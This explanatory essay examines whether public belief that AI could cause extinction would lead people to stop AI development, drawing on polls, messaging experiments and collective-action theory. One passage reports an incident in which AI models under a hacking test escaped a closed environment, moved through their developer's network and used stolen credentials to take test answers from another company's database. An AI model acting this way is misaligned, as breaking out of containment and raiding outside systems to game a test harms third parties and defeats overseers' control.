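# Could public action stop AI development? Belief in the danger, collective action and partial participation

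## The claim and what it assumes

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are building AI systems whose abilities are growing rapidly, and several openly aim to build systems that outdo people at almost every kind of mental work. Some of the researchers who know these systems best think the result could be human extinction. Since 2023, campaigners, authors and forum posters have concluded from this that if people believed AI might kill everyone, they would shut it down. They would refuse to have data centres built near them, vote out the politicians who allowed them, and press for laws and treaties until the work stopped.

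An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all mental work. Frontier AI covers the most capable models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Most campaigners want to stop only frontier work.

### What developers do, and why they need data centres

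A modern AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, which an automated training process adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Adjusting them takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Researchers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was nearly as capable as the leading models in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that performed a million billion of these steps per second would need about 127 years to complete them.

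Developers therefore run thousands of chips at once. Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?* that these chips are specialised, are made by only a few manufacturers and have to sit close together. Developers house them in data centres, which are very large buildings with the power supply and cooling the chips need. A data centre is a convenient target for anyone hoping to stop AI because it is big, expensive and fixed in place, and it usually needs somebody's permission.

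### Why AI might be an existential risk

The worry begins with training, because engineers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can read a model's weights and say with confidence why it made a particular choice, or set them by hand to give it a particular goal. Researchers call the task of making an AI's goals match human intentions "alignment". Poor alignment is a nuisance in a weak system, but in one far more capable than its makers it could lead to loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. Such a system might kill people deliberately, for example to prevent them from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing a goal that took no account of human survival.

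Goedecke's blog post of September 2026, *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, ranks the usual accounts of how AI could kill everyone by plausibility. An engineered pathogen comes first and a nuclear war started by AI second, with robots and self-replicating machines some way behind. Goedecke is unconvinced by the reply that someone would just turn the system off, since a system able to design a plague could also pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself elsewhere. Believers in the danger have two further reasons to be more pessimistic than most people who worry about new technology. The first is that AI may soon do most AI research itself, which Scher and colleagues think could carry models from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or a few years. The second is that a first failure might leave nobody alive to learn from it.

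Experts disagree widely about the odds. PauseAI, a campaign group, reports in its *FAQ* that AI safety researchers' estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it gives a mean of 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI concedes that selection may bias both groups, since people go into safety work because they are worried and into AI because they are hopeful. All these numbers are judgements, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a rate. Goedecke defends the believers' sincerity but finds the scenario too silly to believe. Whether the believers are right is a separate question from what the public would do if it agreed with them.

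An event in July 2026 made the fear of losing control easier to picture. OpenAI (2026) was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could break into computer systems. It had removed some of the usual safeguards to find the upper limit of their ability, and it ran the test in a closed environment with no direct internet access. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the software through which they could install packages, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with an internet connection. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to take the answers from its live database. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026),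 the intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's security team detected it and stopped it.

This was far from a takeover. The models were trying to score well on a test, their safeguards had been deliberately lowered, and people contained them. But OpenAI had not asked them to raid another company, and the closed environment should have made that impossible.

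### The claim in its holders' words

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has published on the danger since at least 2008, gave the best-known version of the claim in TIME in March 2023. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at about the human level across the board) might cause extinction, they said "maybe we should not build AGI, then." He called this saner than anything he had heard from the industry in twenty years. In notes added two days later, he said he did not expect the worldwide halt he was asking for, but he thought a coalition of nuclear powers could bring it about if a lot of people woke up one day and decided they did not want to die.

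He and Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and they answer objections on the book's website. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* applies the argument to governments, claiming that a country that truly understood the threat would have no reason to race ahead, and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for its own people. It leaves open whether leaders will come to believe this. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* adds that society will not stop a suicidal race if it does not know the race is happening. Few would dispute this second claim, that belief is necessary for a halt. The contested claim is the first, which makes belief very nearly sufficient.

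Others take a similar view. Max Winga of the advocacy group ControlAI holds that the obstacle is ignorance, not apathy, according to CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*. PauseAI points out that AGI needs very well-paid engineers, an unrestricted supply of the most complex hardware, and a public that lets the companies carry on, and it believes the public can withdraw that permission. A participant in the online forum thread *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are the public faces of AI safety* puts the argument most bluntly, as "it might kill everyone ⇒ shut it down", and thinks people are right to resist attempts to talk them out of it.

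### The reverse inference

The same implication can be used to accuse people of insincerity, since if belief leads to action, people who do not act do not believe. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 100 million views within days, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Goedecke found that some readers thought this had to be false, because anyone who believed it would be bombing data centres instead of posting. A participant in the forum thread applies a milder test, arguing that someone who says AI might kill everyone and then opposes a moratorium on data centres has taken a confusing position. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies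 warn of catastrophe and spend hundreds of billions of dollars on speeding AI up.

The claim that people who believe AI is dangerous will act to stop it is logically equivalent to the claim that people who don't act don't believe it. Campaigners who expect belief to lead to action therefore share a premise with skeptics who treat inaction as proof of disbelief. Any good explanation of why a sincere believer might not act counts against both views.

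Yudkowsky and Soares themselves offer one such explanation in *Making Sense of the Death Race*. An engineer may think that everyone will probably die, but that his own job barely changes the odds, while the salary is certain. Goedecke's explanation is that many researchers think an aligned superintelligence is humanity's best chance of long-term survival, and that somebody will build one regardless, so they feel obliged to get there first. These people believe in the danger but lack the further belief that stopping is possible, or that it is the best response. Some who want everything stopped are lukewarm about a data-centre ban because they think it would achieve too little. Inaction is therefore poor evidence that people don't believe in the danger, and believing in it doesn't guarantee that they will act.

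### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Many people come to believe that advanced AI could kill everyone.
2. Those who believe it become willing to act, at some cost to themselves.
3. The willing act together.
4. Their joint action stops the construction of data centres or the development of frontier AI.
5. What stops is enough to remove the danger, or to postpone it for long enough to matter.

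Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The first fails if people dismiss the warning because the companies voicing it stand to profit. The second depends on how strong the belief is, and the popular version of the claim is stronger than the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. Their argument concerns leaders who regard superintelligence as certain suicide. They concede that a government which saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might be reckless enough to try building it. The popular version assumes only a belief that AI "might kill everyone", which is much closer to the 5% case.

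The third premise runs into a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people acted, but each person has a reason to leave it to others. Yudkowsky used the term for AI researchers, who keep working because they expect others to continue if they quit. A citizen deciding whether to give up an evening for a planning hearing faces much the same problem. The fourth premise can fail if a town turns away a data centre and the developer builds it in the next county, or if a president vetoes what Congress passes. Even complete success within one country may not satisfy the fifth. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone halted, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

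A chain of five premises like this is weaker than it seems, because the probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

A halt could also come about without every step in the chain. A few convinced heads of government could agree to the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want without any mass movement. Residents can block a data centre over their electricity bills without considering extinction, and Scher and colleagues expect some people to support a halt because they fear unemployment or war. So if the first premise fails, a halt is still possible, but belief in extinction would not be its cause.

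### Four demands under one slogan

"Shut it down" can mean at least four things, which differ in what stops and in when it may start again.

The most sweeping is a permanent ban. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would impose one on superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would define superintelligence to include any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding it. The definition would also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

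The proposal to pause AI development until it is shown to be safe grew out of an open letter of March 2023. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this better than nothing but refused to sign because he considered six months far too little. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* replaced the time period with conditions and narrowed the target. Its signatories want superintelligence prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the political left and right. The organisers said they wanted to create common knowledge of the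 opposition, meaning that everyone knows about it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. This is relevant to the third premise, since people join more readily when they can see that others will.

PauseAI also wants a conditional pause on general systems more powerful than today's, lasting until their makers can prove them safe and they are under democratic control. Sanders and Casar's bill includes a looser conditional pause alongside the permanent ban. This pause would stop advanced development only until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place, which would not require solving alignment.

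Pacing means slowing the growth of AI abilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies called for this in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Gold reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. They left open when those tools should be used.

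The last demand is a moratorium on data centre construction. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, his office said the aim was to ensure the safety of humanity. Under the terms given in a forum post, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, no AI data centre could be built or upgraded until Congress passed an AI safety law. Existing data centres could keep training models throughout, so a movement could win this demand in full without ending any training run. Of all the demands, this one probably makes the fourth premise easiest to satisfy and the fifth hardest.

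### The situation in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. According to Sanders's office, Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged after the Hugging Face break-in that their AI had escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take over in January, when Sanders plans to revive the superintelligence ban, as he says in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Donald Trump takes the opposite view. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). That month he and the heads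 of the leading companies signed an accord that rests largely on voluntary measures. Lawmakers have yet to agree on the core of any AI law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In the first week of December a new group, Irreplaceable, launched a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, thinks that even those who want AI to be unrestricted can see that their position is untenable, and he expects it to collapse dramatically.

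## Whether belief in the danger makes people act

### What people believe

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for people to control. Taken at face value, these answers mean that most American adults already believe in the danger, which satisfies the first of the five premises in the United States. Yet they have not stopped AI development, so either belief leads to less action than the argument requires, or the poll measured something weaker than belief.

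Other polls support the second explanation, because the number of believers falls as the question becomes more demanding. People agree most readily with a general statement. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A poll by the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. But a person can agree while thinking the risk is tiny, much as people support looking out for asteroids.

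For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain why they agreed or disagreed with the statement. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, with many naming climate change. Another 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought it was not a threat yet. One person complained that Siri could not reliably take dictation. Many seemed to think there was no reason to worry about AI now if it could not yet kill everyone.

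Fewer people call extinction likely when the question includes a date. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports a 2023 survey of 2,444 US adults, in which 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's question, as SmarterArticles describes it, gave no date, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to choose. Wording probably explains much of the gap between the 22% and YouGov's 53%, though opinion may also have changed in the two years between the polls. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed a representative online sample of Americans and concluded that extreme pessimism was not the norm and that people were generally positive about AI, according to PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*.

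In the same 2023 survey, 22% thought extinction moderately likely within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot or more in daily life about AI's negative effects. Another 21% worried a fair amount, and 72% worried little or not at all. Wilson argues in *Effective AI Outreach* that at least 22% ought to be worrying a lot. He probably expects too much, since someone can think extinction moderately likely by the 2070s without dwelling on it from day to day, just as most people don't dwell on their own deaths. For extinction within ten years, the share was 9%, close to the share who worried a lot, but the totals don't show whether these were the same people.

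Americans worried somewhat more by early 2025, when Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults for *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2*. The share who worried a fair amount had reached 29%, and about 15% worried more. The other 56% still worried only a little or not at all. Yet the average respondent moderately agreed that AI poses significant danger, scoring 1.2 on a scale from −3 to +3.

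Very few people put AI first. In 2023, only 4% of Americans picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) reports that when researchers asked British adults in 2024 to name the three most likely causes without giving them a list, 9% mentioned AI, 42% nuclear or similar weapons and 58% climate change. The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns for public engagement with AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). How much people care matters more here than whether they agree, because politicians seldom lose votes over an issue few people care much about, even if most agree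 on it. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them.

Support for stopping AI also depends on what would stop. In 2023, 51% of Americans backed a temporary pause on some types of AI development, 25% opposed it and 20% were neutral, according to Rethink Priorities' *AI surveys*. Support for a pause that is temporary and limited to some types of AI does not show majority support for banning superintelligence. Respondents also answered before the Hugging Face break-in and before most of the present campaigns began. Data centres attract much stronger opposition, mainly for local reasons.

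### Testing messages

Perhaps the right message would get people who half believe in the danger to act. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, called this lack of action a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support research projects. In March 2026 it ran a preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults, fixing its method and analysis before collecting data. The trial tested 11 arguments about various harms from AI and measured how willing participants were to act. Environmental harm scored highest on the resulting index, at 100. Job loss scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and extinction 14, the lowest. These scores are not percentages of participants who acted. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

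Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in this trial. The group had already argued in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger over a grievance is the most obvious ingredient of a successful movement. But the researchers did not assign anger at random, so people who were already inclined to act may simply have been angrier. Studies of other campaigns only partly support a link between anger and action. Among 1,375 subscribers to the mailing list of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, people who expected repression tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more willing to act, according to *Emotional responses to state repression predict collective climate action*. But PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports that Stefan Leach's team examined 24,785 petitions on Change.org and found that moral outrage helped them spread but did not always bring in signatures.

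The trial's petition also asked for regulation, not a halt. If someone signs it because data centres use too much water, that doesn't show that they would give up more capable AI. The environmental argument may therefore produce more action but less of the kind that would reduce the risk of extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues reached a similar ranking by a different method. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

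This method produces a ranking, so a message can come last and still persuade people. It also relies on people knowing what moves them. When Ganga Shreedhar's team asked people what sort of climate message would motivate them, they said a gentle and polite one. But when the team tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent ones that told people what to do worked better, according to LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*. Trippenbach and colleagues found a related problem with their winning theme, jobs. People in their focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

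Other experiments measured concern instead of readiness to act. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or benefits. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms, which remained much greater. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read short stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than those built on statistics, mainly because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is among the hardest harms to present this way,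 because it would kill eight billion people rather than one identifiable person and has never happened.

In Wilson's pilot study, 100 people each read one of four short texts on AI risk, and after about three minutes 79% reported being more concerned. But Wilson had no comparison group, and he asked people directly whether the text had changed their minds, which encourages them to say yes. Even if their concern did increase, that wouldn't show whether they went on to do anything about it.

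### Changing minds and getting signatures

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that measured attitudes and actions in the same people. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and animal welfare, while in the control group it discussed a neutral topic. To sign, people had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

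The researchers found no sign that the conversations that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the conversation in one experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight versions in the other experiment, it was 0.18. Correlations from so few versions are very imprecise, and the first result is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.5. The comparison between individual strategies is more informative. In the first experiment, instructing the model to supply plenty of facts about the issue raised support almost three times as much as other instructions did (0.20 against 0.07 on a standardised scale), but increased signatures by about the same amount. In the second, the factual strategy increased signatures the least of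 the eight, by 16.2 points, while a strategy that combined all the others increased them the most, by 23.7 points.

Public education about AI risk consists largely of supplying facts, so this result counts against expecting it to produce action on its own. Belief may still matter, because the correlation compares versions of a message, not people who believe more with people who believe less. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already had. Agreement seems to make people easier to mobilise, but a campaign against AI would still need to give people who agree a reason to act today, as well as convincing those who don't.

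None of the eight petitions concerned AI, and the researchers paid participants to take part. Typing a name and an email address is also far easier than attending a planning hearing or changing one's vote, and stopping AI would require much more of people than signing a petition.

### Why concern seldom becomes action

Psychologists often explain inaction by psychological distance, the feeling that something is remote in time or place, or will happen to other people. AI extinction seems distant in all these ways. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 concerns about AI in the United States found that people worried more about its effects on society than on themselves, but only by about half a point on a 0-to-5 scale, and 54% were equally worried about both.

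Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people respond differently when the danger seems closer. They gave people forecasts that placed the arrival of "transformative AI" as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The researchers did not vary the forecasters' credibility, as ScienceBlog points out, so people may have disbelieved the earlier dates. The study was also about jobs, not survival. Research on climate change is similarly inconsistent, with some studies linking inaction to seeing the danger as distant and others finding no effect or the opposite one.

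Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on how people avoid thinking about death. They draw on terror management theory, according to which people defend themselves against reminders of their own death by dismissing them and clinging to their existing view of the world. They add that people underestimate exponential growth, which makes rapid AI progress sound unrealistic, and engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

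Fear of death may explain little of why people don't take the danger from AI seriously. Nuclear war and climate change are also deadly, and Britons readily name them as likely causes of extinction. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though it showed its audience their own deaths. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes precedent the explanation instead of fear of death. A danger with no precedent is hard to take seriously whether or not it is deadly, and a few visible AI disasters could change that where more warnings could not.

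People may also believe in the danger but see no point in acting, because one signature or one vote will not stop a trillion-dollar industry. This belief is hard to argue with because it is partly correct, and it encourages people to leave the work to others. There is also no obvious thing to do. A family worried about burglary can buy a lock, but nothing comparable protects a household from superintelligence. 80,000 Hours offers some suggestions, starting with telling friends and colleagues about one's concerns. The second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues mildly supports making concrete requests. One of the more effective strategies used "implementation intentions", a standard technique for getting people to decide in advance how they will act. It raised signing by 21.2 points, five more than presenting facts about the issue did.

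Many people also expect good things from AI. In the YouGov poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. In 2023, 48% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, and 31% expected the reverse. A person can consistently think AI might kill everyone and also find it useful at work, but they have something to lose from a halt and will probably need to think the risk fairly high before supporting one.

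### The dispute over leading with extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should lead with nearer harms, especially to jobs and children. They argue that public anger over, say, a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could lead to mandatory safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots.

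Yudkowsky and Soares want campaigners to talk openly about extinction. Their case is strongest when the goal is a halt, because companies can address other complaints without slowing frontier AI. A company can satisfy people who object to a data centre's water use by building one that uses less water, and can satisfy worried parents with a safer chatbot. It is hard to see why anyone would accept a worldwide halt to fix either problem.

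Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes slowing AI down, criticises the search for effective messages as dishonest. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them, but not organisations that survey the public for whatever will turn it against AI. He also thinks people already have an exaggerated idea of the environmental damage that data centres do. If people who believe in the danger win support with an argument that matters little to them and turns out to be overstated, they may lose that support, and the public may trust them less when they talk about extinction.

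The two approaches may be less opposed than this suggests. In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, headlines about catastrophe did not make people care less about present harms. Engagious, an American research firm, tried combining the two approaches in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026 (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Its first script began with current problems, then used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to introduce the danger of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

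Engagious cannot say exactly how much the story mattered, because focus groups are small and it changed other parts of the script at the same time. Still, the result fits the view that precedent is what AI risk has been missing. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies, including incident reporting and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so regulation can evidently win support without fear of extinction. However, none of the six was a halt to AI development, the policy for which that fear would matter most.

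### People who already believe

These experiments measured responses to short messages. Someone who reads a paragraph about extinction and then declines to sign a petition may believe in the danger and still not act, or may not have believed the paragraph. The low scores for extinction in the British and American tests are therefore good evidence of how well slogans work, but weak evidence on whether people who truly believed in the danger would act. People who already believe in it would provide better evidence.

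Some people who believe in the danger make large personal sacrifices. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, taking only vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, started one outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). But Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike over climate change in 2022, and two months after that had spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. He was willing to make sacrifices for a cause before he took up this one, so his case is weak evidence of how the same belief would affect other people.

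Newer recruits are more informative. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* describes Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before the summer of 2026. The Hugging Face break-in and then Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic alarmed her, and she joined a British group called Pull the Plug and helped disrupt a technology industry dinner. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning.

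This is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on the second premise. Within days of the alarming news, several times as many people as usual volunteered. Some of them may have already believed in the danger and needed only a prompt, which would fit what Hackenburg and colleagues found. Still, PauseAI gained only roughly one new volunteer for every 150,000 of the 100 million views of Coxon's post. One person can account for several views, most viewers were probably not persuaded, and volunteering for one organisation is only one way to act. Even so, if most Americans held the belief in the form that moved Emma, many more people would have volunteered for PauseAI.

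Belief in the danger doesn't always make people act against it, since some AI researchers expect a serious chance of catastrophe and keep working on AI. But their salaries and their hopes for an aligned superintelligence give them reasons to continue that most people lack, so they are no more typical of people who believe in the danger than hunger strikers are.

A proper test would follow a large sample of ordinary people for a year or more. Researchers would ask each person to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, and then record donations, memberships, letters to politicians, attendance at meetings and votes. Most importantly, they would compare each person's actions in the months before and after their estimate rose, so that lifelong activists don't distort the result. The test would also show how strong the belief has to be before people act. People may do nothing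 when their estimate rises from 1% to 5%, but reorganise their lives when it rises from 5% to 50%.

The proportion who act would not have to be high. One percent of the Americans represented by YouGov's 53% would be more than a million people, while PauseAI's largest protest up to February 2026, held that month in London, drew about 300.

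## How individual willingness becomes joint action

Far fewer people march against AI than are willing to, because most of those willing would march only if they expected their effort to make a difference and other people to turn up.

### What one person's effort is worth

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic account of the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign succeeds, people who stayed at home benefit as much as those who took part, so everyone is tempted to free ride, which means benefiting without contributing.

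Some invented numbers show how strong the temptation is. Suppose a movement to stop AI would, if it succeeded, cut every American's risk of death by ten percentage points. One more participant has a one-in-ten-million chance of turning failure into success. She values her own life at $10 million, which is close to the figures US government agencies use when they weigh the cost of safety rules. What she can expect to gain for herself by taking part is

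1/10,000,000 × 0.10 × $10,000,000 = $0.10

At $30 an hour, she earns that 10 cents in 12 seconds. A three-hour planning meeting takes $90 worth of her time, 900 times as much.

More fear would hardly change this. If she became certain that AI would kill her unless the movement won, the ten points would become a hundred and her private gain would be one dollar. If she also valued the lives of her husband and three children as much as her own, the gain would be five dollars. Fear for oneself is a weak motive for joining a mass movement because one person has so little influence on the outcome.

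Concern for strangers works differently because there are so many of them. The same ten cents for each of 340 million Americans adds up to $34 million, the equivalent of saving 3.4 lives. The meeting is then worth attending even if she gives a stranger's life only one 350,000th of the weight she gives her own. On this reasoning, most people who join will care at least a little about people they have never met. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence for this from Hong Kong, where more public-spirited students were more likely to protest, even among students with similar political views.

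The $34 million figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the chance of being decisive were a thousand times smaller, the figure would be $34,000, which still easily exceeds the cost of an evening. The calculation explains why altruists act, but someone who expects AI to cure cancer can do the same sum and conclude that she ought to campaign against a halt.

Olson thought large groups mostly got around the problem by offering benefits only to members, as a trade union might with insurance. Protest movements have less to offer, though companionship and pride give people some reason to join. He also thought small groups found it easier to act together, since everyone notices when a member fails to contribute. The research staff of the frontier companies are a much smaller group than the public, and each of them has a far better chance of affecting the outcome than a member of the public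 does. Some have begun to organise. According to *Open Thread 451*, a September 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Pamela Mishkin has set up a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to hold the heads of the companies to their promises about pacing, and Cassie Pritchard is trying to found a trade union focused on safety.

### Waiting for others to start

People in a crowd watch one another, unlike Olson's citizen, who decides alone. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter built a model in which everyone has a participation threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before that person joins. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

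In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but nobody would join the first protester.

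If all 100 people in a crowd have a threshold of 1, nobody acts, even though they are far more willing on average than the people in the first crowd. Each person needs one other to act first.

Two countries whose citizens are equally worried about AI on average could therefore see opposite outcomes, and an ordinary opinion poll would not show why. Much depends on whether there are gaps among the lowest thresholds. One extra person with a threshold of 0 would be enough for the protest to spread in the second crowd, since two protesters would bring in both people with a threshold of 2, those four would bring in the next two, and so on through the square. A hunger striker outside an AI company may matter for this reason even if he persuades nobody that AI is dangerous. The model gives another reason not to infer disbelief from inaction, because many people who stay quiet may be waiting for others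 to act first.

Expectations can produce the same effect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that many accounts of gradual AI catastrophe show society moving towards disaster without meaningful opposition, as though people would not react. He borrows the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. If enough people think that nobody can stop AI, they won't try, and they will turn out to have been right. The comparison is a little too encouraging to protesters, though, because acting early doesn't benefit them as it benefits customers who withdraw their money before the bank fails.

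### When other people's plans keep protesters at home

Granovetter's model assumes that the more people protest, the more others will want to. Cantoni and colleagues tested this on Hong Kong's march of 1 July 2016, a yearly protest against Chinese Communist Party rule. A week beforehand, they asked students at one university whether they planned to march and had them guess what share of the other students in the study planned to, paying a small bonus for accurate guesses. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students the actual share, about 17%, and told the rest nothing. Two weeks after the march, they asked who had gone. In all, 1,234 students completed the three surveys.

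Students who had guessed below 17% raised their estimates of the turnout when they received the figure, and then marched less often than similar students who had not received it. Students who had guessed too high learned that fewer people were coming, and marched more often. Both results went against Granovetter's assumption.

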